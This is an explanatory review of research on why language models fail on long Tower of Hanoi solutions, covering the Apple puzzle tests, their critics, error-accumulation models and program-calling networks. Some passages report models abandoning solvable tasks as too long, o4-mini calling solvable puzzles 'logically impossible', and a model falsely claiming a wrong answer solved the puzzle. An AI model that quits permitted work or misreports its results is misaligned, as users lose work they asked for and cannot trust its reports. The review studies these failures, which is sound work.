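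*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why writing out steps helps networks solve longer problems on some tasks than on others. In the simplest case, exactly one action leads from any state to any other, like turning a clock hand from one hour to another. A network trained on short chains of these actions can directly handle much longer ones. For more complicated actions, the paper proves that a network can extend its range in stages by training repeatedly on chains it has written itself.

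Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tried this kind of gradual lengthening in practice. They trained a small transformer without position coding on two million additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The network then answered 50,000 problems with 17 digits, and the researchers added its answers to the training data and repeated the process with one more digit each round. By the end, the network added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers had supplied correct answers only for the original problems of up to 16 digits. The same method extended copying from 10 digits to more than 120.

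Training a network on its own answers to slightly longer problems can work because a network trained on problems of up to n digits often gets many with n + 1 digits right. On multiplication and on finding paths through mazes, the method failed because the network's mistakes accumulated in its training data. Two filters, one based on answer length and the other on a majority vote, fixed this.

This method does not show that training on short examples teaches a rule for every length, because the network has already practised on 99 digits by the time it reaches 100. Adding a disk is also a much bigger step than adding a digit. Going from 16 digits to 17 makes the problem about 6 percent longer, whereas going from six disks to seven takes the solution from 63 moves to 127. The network would have to get some solutions right at about twice the length it had practised before it could learn from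 them. Wrong solutions would be easy to filter out, though, because a simulator can check every move.

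## How language models performed on the puzzle

Researchers who train a small network on short examples know which lengths it has never seen, but nobody outside the companies that built Claude and o3-mini knows this about those models. The practical test is therefore to give such a model taller and taller towers until it fails, and examine how it fails. Shojaee and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in June 2025 and revised it that November.

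### How the Apple tests worked

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because scores on mathematics benchmarks can be misleading. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American contest for high school students, than on the 2024 problems, although human contestants did better in 2025. The older problems may have been in the models' training data. Puzzles also let researchers raise the difficulty without changing the rules. However, Shojaee and colleagues think the training data probably includes standard programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so using this puzzle does not fully avoid the training-data problem.

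The system prompt gave the rules, a seven-move example for three disks and the answer format. The user prompt described the starting position and the goal for n disks. The system prompt also required the model to write out the complete list of moves for every solution it explored in its thinking. A reasoning model that followed this instruction would write a correct solution at least twice, once in its thinking and once in its answer.

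The main comparisons were between versions of the same model with and without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run either way, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also tested o3-mini at its medium and high settings, and a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI does not reveal o3-mini's thinking, so the researchers could count its thinking tokens but not study its steps. None of the models could use tools such as a code interpreter.

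Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, was 1, so the program drew tokens with exactly the probabilities the model gave them.

For every move, the simulator checked that the pegs existed, that the starting peg had a disk on it, that the named disk was on top, and that it did not land on a smaller one. If an answer failed, the researchers recorded the position of the first illegal move. The model may have made a mistake earlier, because a legal move can also be wrong, such as first moving disk 1 in the wrong direction.

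Twenty-five attempts are also too few to distinguish a model that rarely solves a tower from one that never does. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving it on each attempt would fail all 25 attempts about 7 percent of the time.

### Accuracy at each size

| Disks | Shortest solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 moves | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking is almost always right |
| 7 | 127 | Accuracy of the reasoning models begins to fall |
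| 8 | 255 | DeepSeek-R1 solves 18.2 percent; the first illegal move typically comes around move 40 or 50 |
| 9 | 511 | DeepSeek-R1 solves none |
| 10 | 1,023 | Accuracy is near zero; the first illegal move typically comes around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | Accuracy is near zero; the first illegal move can come before move 50 |

The 18.2 percent figure can't be a share of 25 attempts, since each attempt would count for four percentage points. It would fit four correct answers out of 22, and the researchers excluded answers that were not in the requested format.

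On small towers, the ordinary versions did about as well as the reasoning versions, or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but made little difference from eight disks on because both versions failed. Over all sizes, the reasoning versions got further on average before their first illegal move, but where they failed varied more. With eight or more disks, the ordinary versions sometimes got further.

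The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the towers grew, until about the size at which their accuracy fell to zero. Beyond that size they wrote less, although most runs were well below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the drop as a limit on how much these models can gain from further thinking. A model that did not attempt to write out a thousand moves would produce the same pattern.

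Because the prompt asked for complete lists of moves in the thinking, the researchers could also run each of Claude's trial solutions through the simulator. With one to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and then wrote wrong ones. With five to seven disks, its later attempts were slightly better than its earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none of its attempts were correct at any stage, and it often stuck with an early wrong solution and used up its remaining tokens. So the failures on towers of eight or more disks did not come from mistakes in copying a correct solution into the answer.

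The rules in the earlier section show that each move of the shortest solution depends only on its number and on whether n is odd or even, so the solutions for 8, 10 and 12 disks begin with the same 255 moves. If Claude was following the shortest solution, it made its first illegal move on the 12-disk tower before move 50, in a sequence that it wrote correctly for 10 disks. The difficulty of the moves cannot explain the difference. The cause could be chance, the preceding thinking text, or the mention of 12 disks in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues regard the difference as a sign that the models do not apply one method consistently across sizes.

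How hard a puzzle is for a model also depends on more than the number of moves. In River Crossing, another of the four puzzles in the study, people have to cross a river in a small boat without leaving certain combinations of them together. Claude almost always wrote the 31 moves for five disks correctly, but it failed on a version of River Crossing with an 11-move solution, typically at about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing are rarer on the web. If so, some of the success on small towers may come from familiarity with the puzzle.

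### What the revision changed

The November version has an appendix responding to critics, many of whom had objected that tall towers need more text than the models are allowed to write. In response, the researchers removed all towers of more than 12 disks. Twelve is a natural cutoff because, at roughly eight tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 65,500 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. The 12-disk solution takes about 32,800 tokens, so there isn't room to write it twice. The limit could therefore still affect 12-disk runs in which the model follows the instruction to list its moves in its thinking and then repeats them in its answer.

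The token limit can't explain the failures on eight disks, where a full solution takes about 2,000 tokens. The researchers also point out that the first illegal move usually comes about 15 percent of the way through the solution with eight disks and 10 percent with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeats the test with towers of up to eight disks, again asking for the whole solution in one response, and none of the answers reached the token limit.

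Other critics blamed the random drawing of tokens. If each draw carries a small risk of picking a bad token, the risks add up over hundreds of moves. The researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. It solved no eight-disk towers, compared with 18.2 percent with random drawing. One would expect this if the most probable token is sometimes wrong, because at temperature 0 the model repeats the same mistake on every attempt, while random drawing occasionally avoids it.

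The revision also restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs of people, because larger groups need a bigger boat. Accuracy on that puzzle had already collapsed at three pairs, and the change does not affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

### Tests that supplied the procedure

A model could fail on eight disks because it lacks a general procedure or because it can't carry out the one it has. To distinguish these causes, Shojaee and colleagues added the recursive program to the prompt. Their version is essentially the five-line program described earlier, except that it stops at one disk instead of zero. The prompt also included a note to keep track of the top disk on each peg. The model now only had to execute the program, but its accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

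Critics replied that the models already knew the recursive program, so giving it to them again changed nothing. The researchers therefore ran the same test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which rows of red and blue checkers have to swap sides. Supplying an algorithm did not help either. But the algorithm was a search that tries each legal move in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model following it still has to explore the puzzle, so this is a weaker test of execution than the Tower of Hanoi test.

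The recursive program may also be a poor procedure for a language model, because it relies on a stack of unfinished goals that a list of moves doesn't record. *A model of errors in transformers* instead uses the binary rule, which determines the disk to move from the move's number. The puzzle always has ten disks, but the prompt asks only for the first c moves, and c varies. The disk labels are shuffled, so a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed when c was large.

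In the Apple tests, adding a disk makes both the tower taller and the answer longer. In this experiment the height stays the same, so the longer answer alone is enough to lower accuracy.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave the models still more help by putting an optimal strategy in the prompt and having them write down the position of every disk after each move, so they didn't have to work out the positions from a list of moves. They tested o4-mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Qwen3-235B from Alibaba and DeepSeek-V3.1, all without tools. Even so, the models generally did worse when they wrote the whole solution in one response than when a program asked for one move per call. The two OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better at higher settings.

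Pushkin and Abbé then examined the mistakes o4-mini made at each step. On the Tower of Hanoi, its mistakes were mostly wrong moves. On Checker Jumping, it mostly chose the right move but wrote down the new position wrongly, for example by leaving one checker out of a long row of red checkers. This fits the theory of copying described earlier, since the disks are numbered and checkers of one colour look the same. The model therefore seems to write down the Tower of Hanoi board fairly well, but it still has to work out the right move from it.

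### Later models and other ways to fail

*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes a wrong answer for a seven-disk tower from Qwen3-4B, a small model run with thinking turned off. The first 22 moves are legal, but move 23 puts disk 5 on top of disk 3, and about 40 more invalid moves follow. The answer ends at move 63 and falsely states that all the disks are on the target peg. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

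In other failures, the model stops and explains that the task is too long. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often this happens. They gave each of six reasoning models 270 problems with up to 12 disks, 30 at each size, and mention no tools. Connection errors left 1,585 usable answers. Their analysis of correct answers covers 1,007 of these, so the models solved about 64 percent overall. This average covers all sizes, and accuracy generally fell as the towers grew.

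A panel of language models then read the reasoning in each failed attempt and looked for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". The researchers counted a failure as giving up if the tested model abandoned the task with such a statement, and as a failure of ability if it tried and got the moves wrong.

| Model | Share of its failures in which it gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
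| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The top two models in the table, which are also the two whose thinking Shojaee and colleagues could read, gave up on nearly all of the hardest problems. Some of the collapse in the Apple study may therefore have been refusal rather than error, although the illegal moves it reports must come from runs in which the models attempted a solution. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely gave up, and most of its failures were wrong solutions. The method relies on what the models write, so it misses cases where a model cuts its effort short without giving a reason in its output.

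Even among attempts by the same model at the same size, answers were correct about 15 percentage points less often when the panel found worry about length in the reasoning. Correct answers that contained such worry were 54 percent longer than those without it.

Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to remove the habit by further training GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, on correct solutions that showed no sign of this worry. They trained a comparison model on all correct solutions, including those that showed it. The training towers had even numbers of disks, and the researchers tested the models on towers with odd numbers.

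| Problems solved, out of 30 | 3 disks | 5 disks | 7 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B before the training | 29 | 23 | 1 |
| Trained on solutions without the worry | 29 | 25 | 2 |
| Trained on all correct solutions | 28 | 14 | 0 |

After the training, the panel's measure of worry at seven disks fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but the model solved only one more problem. It wrote long chains of thought and still got the answer wrong. Giving up was not the main obstacle on taller towers, at least for this model.

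In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine kinds of puzzle in April 2026. The prompts contained the rules but no worked examples, and the models had no tools. As in the Apple study, a program checked every move. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels of difficulty, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth.

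The paper doesn't give the number of disks at each level, so readers can't tell whether these models got past the eight disks at which the earlier ones failed. It also reports a single outcome for each model at each level, whereas Shojaee and colleagues used 25 attempts. GPT-5 Pro had the best results over all nine puzzles, with about 80 percent solved, but its failure at the fourth level of this one could be due to a single unlucky attempt.

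None of these studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026, so they don't show how tall a tower the newest models can solve when they have to write out every move themselves.

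## Why accuracy falls as disks are added

In the Apple tests, Claude solved five disks almost every time and ten disks almost never, even with the recursive program in the prompt. Researchers have offered four explanations. The list of moves may be too long for the output limit, small errors may accumulate, the model may lose track of where the disks are, or it may abandon the attempt because the list is so long. More than one may be true, but they predict different patterns of failure.

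### Output limits

Soon after the Apple paper appeared, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models had failed because the solutions to tall towers were longer than the models were allowed to write. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of Lawsen's paper.

The first version of Lawsen's comment took the Apple prompt's instruction about listing moves to mean that a model had to write out the whole list so far after every move. At 10 tokens per move, a solution with M moves would then take

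10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1)

tokens. Six disks would take 20,160 tokens and seven would take 81,280, which is over the limit of 64,000. On this reading, the limit fell almost exactly where the models began to fail.

But as several readers pointed out, the models did not repeat the list after every move on tall towers and went straight to the final list. If they had repeated it, eight disks would have taken 326,400 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 could not have solved any eight-disk towers. The comment was also inconsistent, giving 5 tokens per move in its text but using 10 in its formula. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* later repeated the estimate, but its formula for the tallest possible tower leaves out a square root and gives 13 disks, although the paper states seven or eight.

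In the revised comment, Lawsen counts the list of moves once, so n disks take about 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens. By this count, the token limit allows twelve disks (40,950 tokens) but not thirteen (81,910). Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapses well before this limit and suggests that the models stop before they run out of tokens.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, made a similar calculation with 8 tokens per move. They also put the limit at 13 disks and treated this as matching the failures in the Apple study, but DeepSeek-R1 already failed every puzzle at nine disks, where the move list takes about 4,100 tokens. Even with the 10,000 to 20,000 tokens that Khan and colleagues add for thinking, most of the token limit is unused.

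Lawsen later said the comment was a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. In a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" that readers could not tell from serious research, and adds, "I'd messed up". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus used this to dismiss the rebuttal and said its argument did not explain the data. Marcus was right about the Tower of Hanoi, but the comment was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

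Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a proper statistical test. Their success suggests that the models know the recursive procedure, but it does not help distinguish between the four explanations, which are all compatible with the models knowing it.

The strongest evidence against output limits as the explanation is how early the errors occur, which Shojaee and colleagues stress in their reply. On eight disks, a first illegal move at around move 40 comes only 320 to 400 tokens into the list, less than 1 percent of the limit. Output limits may contribute to the failures at 12 disks, but they cannot explain the failures at eight to ten.

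### Small errors that accumulate

Let e be the per-move error rate, the probability that the next move is wrong when all earlier moves were right. The first move is right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and so on. If e is the same for every move, the probability that the whole shortest solution is right is

accuracy = (1 − e)^(2^n − 1).

An accuracy of 50 percent requires e = 1 − 0.5^(1/(2^n − 1)), which is close to 0.693 / (2^n − 1). The table gives this rate for several heights. The last column is for a model whose error rate stays at 0.27 percent.

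| Disks (n) | Moves | Error rate that gives 50% accuracy | Accuracy if e = 0.27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2.2% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 0.54% | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.27% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.14% | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.068% | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.017% | 0.0015% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.00007% | practically 0 |

Each extra disk roughly squares the accuracy, because the longer solution contains two copies of the shorter one. A model can therefore fall from 92 percent accuracy at five disks to 6 percent at ten with the same error rate per move. At 20 disks, a model needs an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to reach even 50 percent accuracy.

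Khan and colleagues criticise the Apple study for not comparing its results with this formula. They calculate that a model that gets each move right 99.99 percent of the time would solve the 13-disk puzzle only 44 percent of the time.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fits the formula reasonably well. It solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk towers, which implies an error rate of 0.67 percent per move. At that rate it would solve about 3 percent of nine-disk towers, and 25 attempts would all fail about 43 percent of the time, so its score of zero at nine disks is unsurprising.

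A constant error rate fits the positions of the errors less well, because errors seem to be more common near the start of the list than it predicts. With a rate of 0.67 percent per move, half of the failed eight-disk answers would go wrong before about move 79. In the Apple tests, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50, and the first wrong move may have come even earlier. The typical figure covers several models, so it may not be exact for DeepSeek-R1.

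If Claude's error rate per move were constant, its first error should also come at about the same move with 10 disks as with 12. Instead, it came after move 100 with 10 disks and before move 50 with 12. This is only weak evidence against a constant rate, because the position of the first error varies a lot from run to run. If both figures are medians of 25 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of 50 moves roughly one time in ten.

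#### Randomness in the output

Some critics blamed the drop in accuracy on the random drawing of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied with the temperature-0 test described earlier, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved no eight-disk towers.

This is good evidence that random drawing is not the main problem, but it does not rule out errors inside the network. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and there is only one standard eight-disk puzzle, so the test is close to a single trial. A model with an 18.2 percent chance of success would fail a single trial about four times in five. Temperature 0 also seems to cause its own problems. In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature 0 but not until 30 blocks with random drawing.

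The Apple researchers also point out that accuracy collapsed on two puzzles with short solutions, River Crossing with 11 moves and Checker Jumping with 24. An accuracy of 5 percent over 11 moves would require an error rate of 24 percent per move, far too high to be an occasional slip. But these puzzles may be harder because the model has to find the moves, so they are weak evidence about errors in following a known procedure.

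#### An error model with two parameters

*A model of errors in transformers* replaces the constant error rate with a theory of where the errors come from. It compares the real network with an imaginary one that does the task perfectly. The real network's attention differs slightly from the perfect one's, and the differences add up as the task gets longer. The real network writes a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold.

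The theory has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise. The other, q, is the number of directions in which an error can plausibly push the output, and it is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The error in each direction follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The general formula is complicated, but for q = 2 it reduces to

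accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)).

The next table compares this with a constant error rate. Lengths are relative to the length at which accuracy is 50 percent.

| Relative length | Constant error rate | Error model with q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 4 | 6% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

In the error model, accuracy stays near perfect for longer than it would with a constant error rate, then drops more steeply. A graph of accuracy would therefore look more like a sudden collapse, although the underlying error grows smoothly. At very long lengths, accuracy falls more slowly than with a constant rate.

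The researchers tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. They report that their formula fits most of the results closely, while a constant error rate does not fit them well. One task was the ten-disk tower with shuffled labels described earlier, where the prompt supplied the procedure. They conclude that accumulated errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, caused the collapse.

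The fit to the curve is only weak evidence for the theory behind it, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many curves that start near 100 percent and fall towards zero. The researchers also found that a version in which the errors add up more slowly, as independent random errors would, fits about as well.

Ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro was the one case that the formula did not fit at all. The researchers suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When their prompt forced it to follow a single method, the formula fitted. If Claude likewise changes its method with the number of disks, that would explain why it failed earlier on 12 disks than on 10.

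An experiment on multiplication also gives more direct evidence that attention is at fault. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every digit with its place in the number, so that attention could find the right digit more easily. Flash did better with these labels than either it or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### Losing track of the disks

A list of Hanoi moves doesn't include the disks' current positions, and working them out gets harder as the list grows. If this causes the failures, later moves should have a higher error rate than earlier ones.

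Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose an error rate of this kind. At step d it is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the rate at the start, γ measures how fast attention weakens, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still read its own earlier text well. Adding up the rates over m steps gives an upper limit on the chance of an answer without mistakes:

exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

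If the error rate were constant, the exponent would have only the first term. The second term comes from the rise in the error rate and grows with the square of the number of steps. The fitted error rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without extended reasoning, starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. After about 22 steps, the chance of a correct answer has fallen to half.

In Guo and colleagues' main test, models had to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, rather than solve the Tower of Hanoi. A simple search program solves these ordering problems in less than a tenth of a second. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of the problems that needed ten swaps, 34 percent of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10 percent of those that needed more than 50. A rising error rate fitted these results significantly better than a constant one. For all twelve models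 tested, accuracy fell below half at between 19 and 31 steps.

On problems with more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17 to 42 percent unaided and 76 to 94 percent with an exact solver. Most of the remaining errors came from passing information to and from the solver. Because the solver both tracks the state and finds the right swaps, the improvement doesn't show that the models had lost track of the state.

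The models' own descriptions of the state are better evidence. Guo and colleagues compared the arrangements each model claimed to have reached with those its swaps actually produced. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the score fell from 0.83 at five steps to 0.23 at 30 and 0.04 at 50. Among the failed answers, 35 percent went wrong mainly by mixing up positions in the state and 27 percent by applying an operation incorrectly.

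The cause of the drift is less certain. In the models whose internals Guo and colleagues could inspect, attention spread over more tokens as the text grew, but this accounts for only about 11 percent of the rise in errors that their theory requires. They did not measure the rest. Cutting the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left the result for one 70-billion-weight model almost unchanged.

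GPT-4o's error rates do not carry over to the Tower of Hanoi. At those rates, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about a third of the time, whereas Claude almost always completed them. The Tower of Hanoi also has a smaller state, since an eight-disk board takes 13 bits to record and an order of 16 items takes about 44.

The Apple results fit a steady rise in the error rate worse than they fit a constant rate. If DeepSeek-R1's error rate on eight disks started at zero and rose steadily to whatever level gives its 18.2 percent accuracy, half of its failed answers would go wrong after about move 142. With a constant rate, half would go wrong after about move 79. In the Apple tests, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50. Many of the failed runs probably had a problem from early on, such as a wrong opening move or a poor method.

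#### Showing the model the board

If losing track of the disks were the only problem, showing the model their positions would solve it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning. The model moved one disk at a time by sending commands to a program, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each legal one.

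Accuracy collapsed at a smaller number of disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution in one response. The models often returned to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, they repeated a series of moves they had already made from that position after about 40 percent of these returns. As disks were added, the models' choices moved further from both optimal and random choices, a pattern that random noise alone would not produce. The researchers think the models were following fixed habits that did not suit the position.

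This result is evidence against losing track of the puzzle's state as the only cause, but the experiment was small, with a single run per setting. The models' task also differed from writing out the whole solution, which a model can do by reciting a standard list of moves. Once a model has strayed from the shortest route, that list no longer helps, and it has to plan from an unfamiliar position. The models' earlier moves also stayed in their input, so the text they had to read kept growing.

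Pushkin and Abbé removed that growing text by having their program ask for one move per call, giving the model the current position but none of the earlier moves. This generally gave better results than a single long response. The models had the position written down in both conditions, so the accumulated text, including any earlier mistakes in it, probably caused the difference. They also tested an intermediate method, in which the model wrote as many moves as it could and then started again from the position it had reached.

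### Giving up

A model may also fail because it does not try to write the whole list of moves. Lawsen cites a repeat of the Apple test in which a model said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, made a similar point about the drop in thinking tokens on the tallest towers. The Decoder quotes him as saying the models recognise their limits and look for alternatives to writing out thousands of moves, which he calls "evidence of good judgment".

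The error formula gives some support to Chan's view. A model with an error rate of 0.27 percent would solve a 12-disk tower about once in 68,000 attempts, so writing out the 4,095 moves would be a waste of effort. On this account, models give up partly because of their errors. A model could also give up for worse reasons. When Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini solvable River Crossing puzzles without tools, including one with five pairs and a boat for three people, it sometimes declared them "logically impossible".

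Giving up does not explain the illegal moves in the Apple tests. The Apple study may have excluded some of the clearest refusals, because its researchers analysed only answers in the requested format. But in the failures that Igbinedion and colleagues analysed, giving up was common in some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Giving up early does not seem to be the main obstacle, because encouraging models to keep going raised their accuracy only slightly in two experiments. The training experiment by Igbinedion and colleagues reduced a small model's concern about length, but the model solved only one more problem on seven disks. In Guo and colleagues' swapping puzzles, about 21 percent of the failed answers had ended too early, but a prompt that encouraged the models to write more raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. In both cases, models that kept going mostly made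 mistakes instead.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would be to run one model many times on a tower of fixed height and record the first move in each run that differs from the shortest solution. Researchers could then calculate the error rate at each move, which is the share of runs that get the move wrong after getting every earlier move right.

| Explanation | What the failed answers should look like |
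|---|---|
| Output limit | All moves are right until the list breaks off at the limit |
| Constant error rate | The error rate is the same at every move, so first errors are most common early on |
| Losing track of the disks | The error rate rises along the list and is higher on even-numbered moves |
| Giving up | All moves are right until the list ends, well before the limit |
| A method that changes from run to run | Errors bunch near the start, while some runs continue without mistakes |

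Even-numbered moves matter because only they depend on where the larger disks are.

Twenty-five runs are far too few to show where in a solution first errors tend to occur. If a model solves half of its eight-disk towers, 25 runs give only about 12 first errors over 255 moves, whereas 1,000 runs would give about 500. The researchers would also need to separate out answers that take a legal detour, since these can still reach the goal.

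Another experiment would ask for only the first 100 moves on towers of 8, 10 and 12 disks. The correct answers are identical, and disk 8 and the larger disks never move in them. The answers are also short enough that a model should neither reach its output limit nor give up. With a constant error rate of 0.27 percent per move, it would be right about 76 percent of the time at all three heights. If it did worse on 12 disks, the number of disks in the prompt must have affected its method, as Shojaee and colleagues suspect.

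Restarting a model halfway through a solution would test whether its errors depend on the length of the text. After move 128 of the eight-disk solution, the largest disk is in place and the other seven are stacked on one peg, so the remaining 127 moves are a complete seven-disk solution. Researchers could compare a model that reaches this point without a mistake with one that starts there with no earlier text. If the error rate is constant, both should be equally accurate on the last 127 moves, but if the earlier text causes the errors, the model that starts there should do better.

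Shuffled disk labels would also make the temperature-0 test more informative. There are 40,320 ways to assign eight labels to eight disks, so researchers could give the model thousands of puzzles whose solutions differ only in the names of the disks. If errors depend on small differences in the input, the model should solve some versions and fail others, even though it always picks the most probable token.

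## Neural systems that do solve large towers

Three kinds of neural system have solved towers of 12 disks or more. In 2019, a small network trained on only two disks solved a tower of 12, and a proof extends the result to any height. In June 2025, several language models wrote short programs that print the solution for 15 disks. That November, a system that made more than three million calls to a small language model produced all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without a mistake.

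In the Apple tests, a single model had to supply the procedure, keep track of the disks and avoid errors, all in one long text. These systems get help with some of those tasks.

| System | Source of the procedure | Where the state is | What guards against errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that calls programs | Training finds the order of the actions. The designers supply the actions and the recursion | In a simulated puzzle and a stack of unfinished calls | Tests of the result during training, then a proof |
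| Language model that writes a program | The model, which probably met the program in its training data | In the memory of the computer that runs the program | The computer makes no slips, but nothing checks the program |
| One move per call | The researchers' prompt | In text that each call passes to the next | A vote among several answers |

### Networks that call programs

In 2016, Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas designed a network called the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), which chooses programs to run instead of writing out an answer. Some programs in its library are basic actions, such as writing a digit or moving a pointer one place left, and others call further programs. At each step, the network reads a small part of the problem and picks the next program.

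A stack holds the unfinished calls, as in the recursive Hanoi program. The network's memory, a list of numbers that changes at every step, resets to zero when a new call begins. When the call ends, the stack restores the caller's memory.

NPI learns from execution traces, which record every call a correct program makes, including the calls made by its subprograms. In the original trace for adding two numbers, the main program alternates between adding a column and moving one column left until the digits run out. The network's memory carries over from step to step through the whole loop, so adding numbers longer than those in training makes it run for more steps than it did in training.

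*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) removed this dependence on length by changing the traces. In the new traces, the program adds one column, moves left, and calls itself to add the rest. Each call starts with a blank memory and lasts the same number of steps, whether the numbers have three digits or 5,000.

They did the same for bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The network trained on 100 traces from lists of two numbers. The table shows how it did on 30 random lists of each length.

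| Length of list | No recursion | Recursion in the main program only | Recursion in the inner loops too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Making only the main program recursive hardly helped, because the inner programs still looped through the whole list.

Recursion also makes it possible to prove that a trained network is right at every length. Let V be the set of all sequences of inputs that the network can meet within a single call. If every call has a limited number of steps and takes in only a small part of the problem, V is finite. Cai and colleagues then check that

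M(i) = P(i) for every i in V,

where M(i) is the network's next choice and P(i) is the choice of the correct program. If they always agree, the network handles the smallest problems correctly and always reduces a larger problem to a smaller one in the right way. By induction, it is correct at every length.

For addition, 20,181 problems cover every case that can arise between two neighbouring columns. Quicksort, another sorting method, needed only one list of ten numbers. Bubble sort also needed only one list, but the researchers first had to change the network's input from the numbers themselves to just which of two numbers was larger. The networks passed all these checks.

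The addition network without recursion also got every test right, up to 5,000 digits. But its memory carries over from column to column, so no finite list covers every case that could arise, and these results don't prove that it can add longer numbers correctly.

The guarantee depends on the designers already knowing the algorithm, because they write it into the traces and use it to work out V. The method also needs a manageable number of cases, which is hard to get when the inputs are, for example, images of handwritten digits.

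### AlphaNPI on the Tower of Hanoi

Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, trained a network of this kind without traces. Their system, AlphaNPI, needs only a test for each program in the library, which gives a reward of 1 if the program succeeded and 0 if it did not.

AlphaNPI uses a search method from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, to find actions that earn the reward. Before each action, the search tries possible continuations, guided by the network. Training then adjusts the network to favour the actions the search chose.

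For the Tower of Hanoi, each peg has a role as source, auxiliary or target. The library has five programs: solve the tower, swap the roles of source and auxiliary, swap the roles of auxiliary and target, move a disk from source to target, and stop. The network receives five yes-or-no values. Three indicate whether each move is legal (source to auxiliary, auxiliary to target, source to target), and the other two indicate whether there is only one disk and whether the puzzle is solved. The network never receives the number of disks or their positions.

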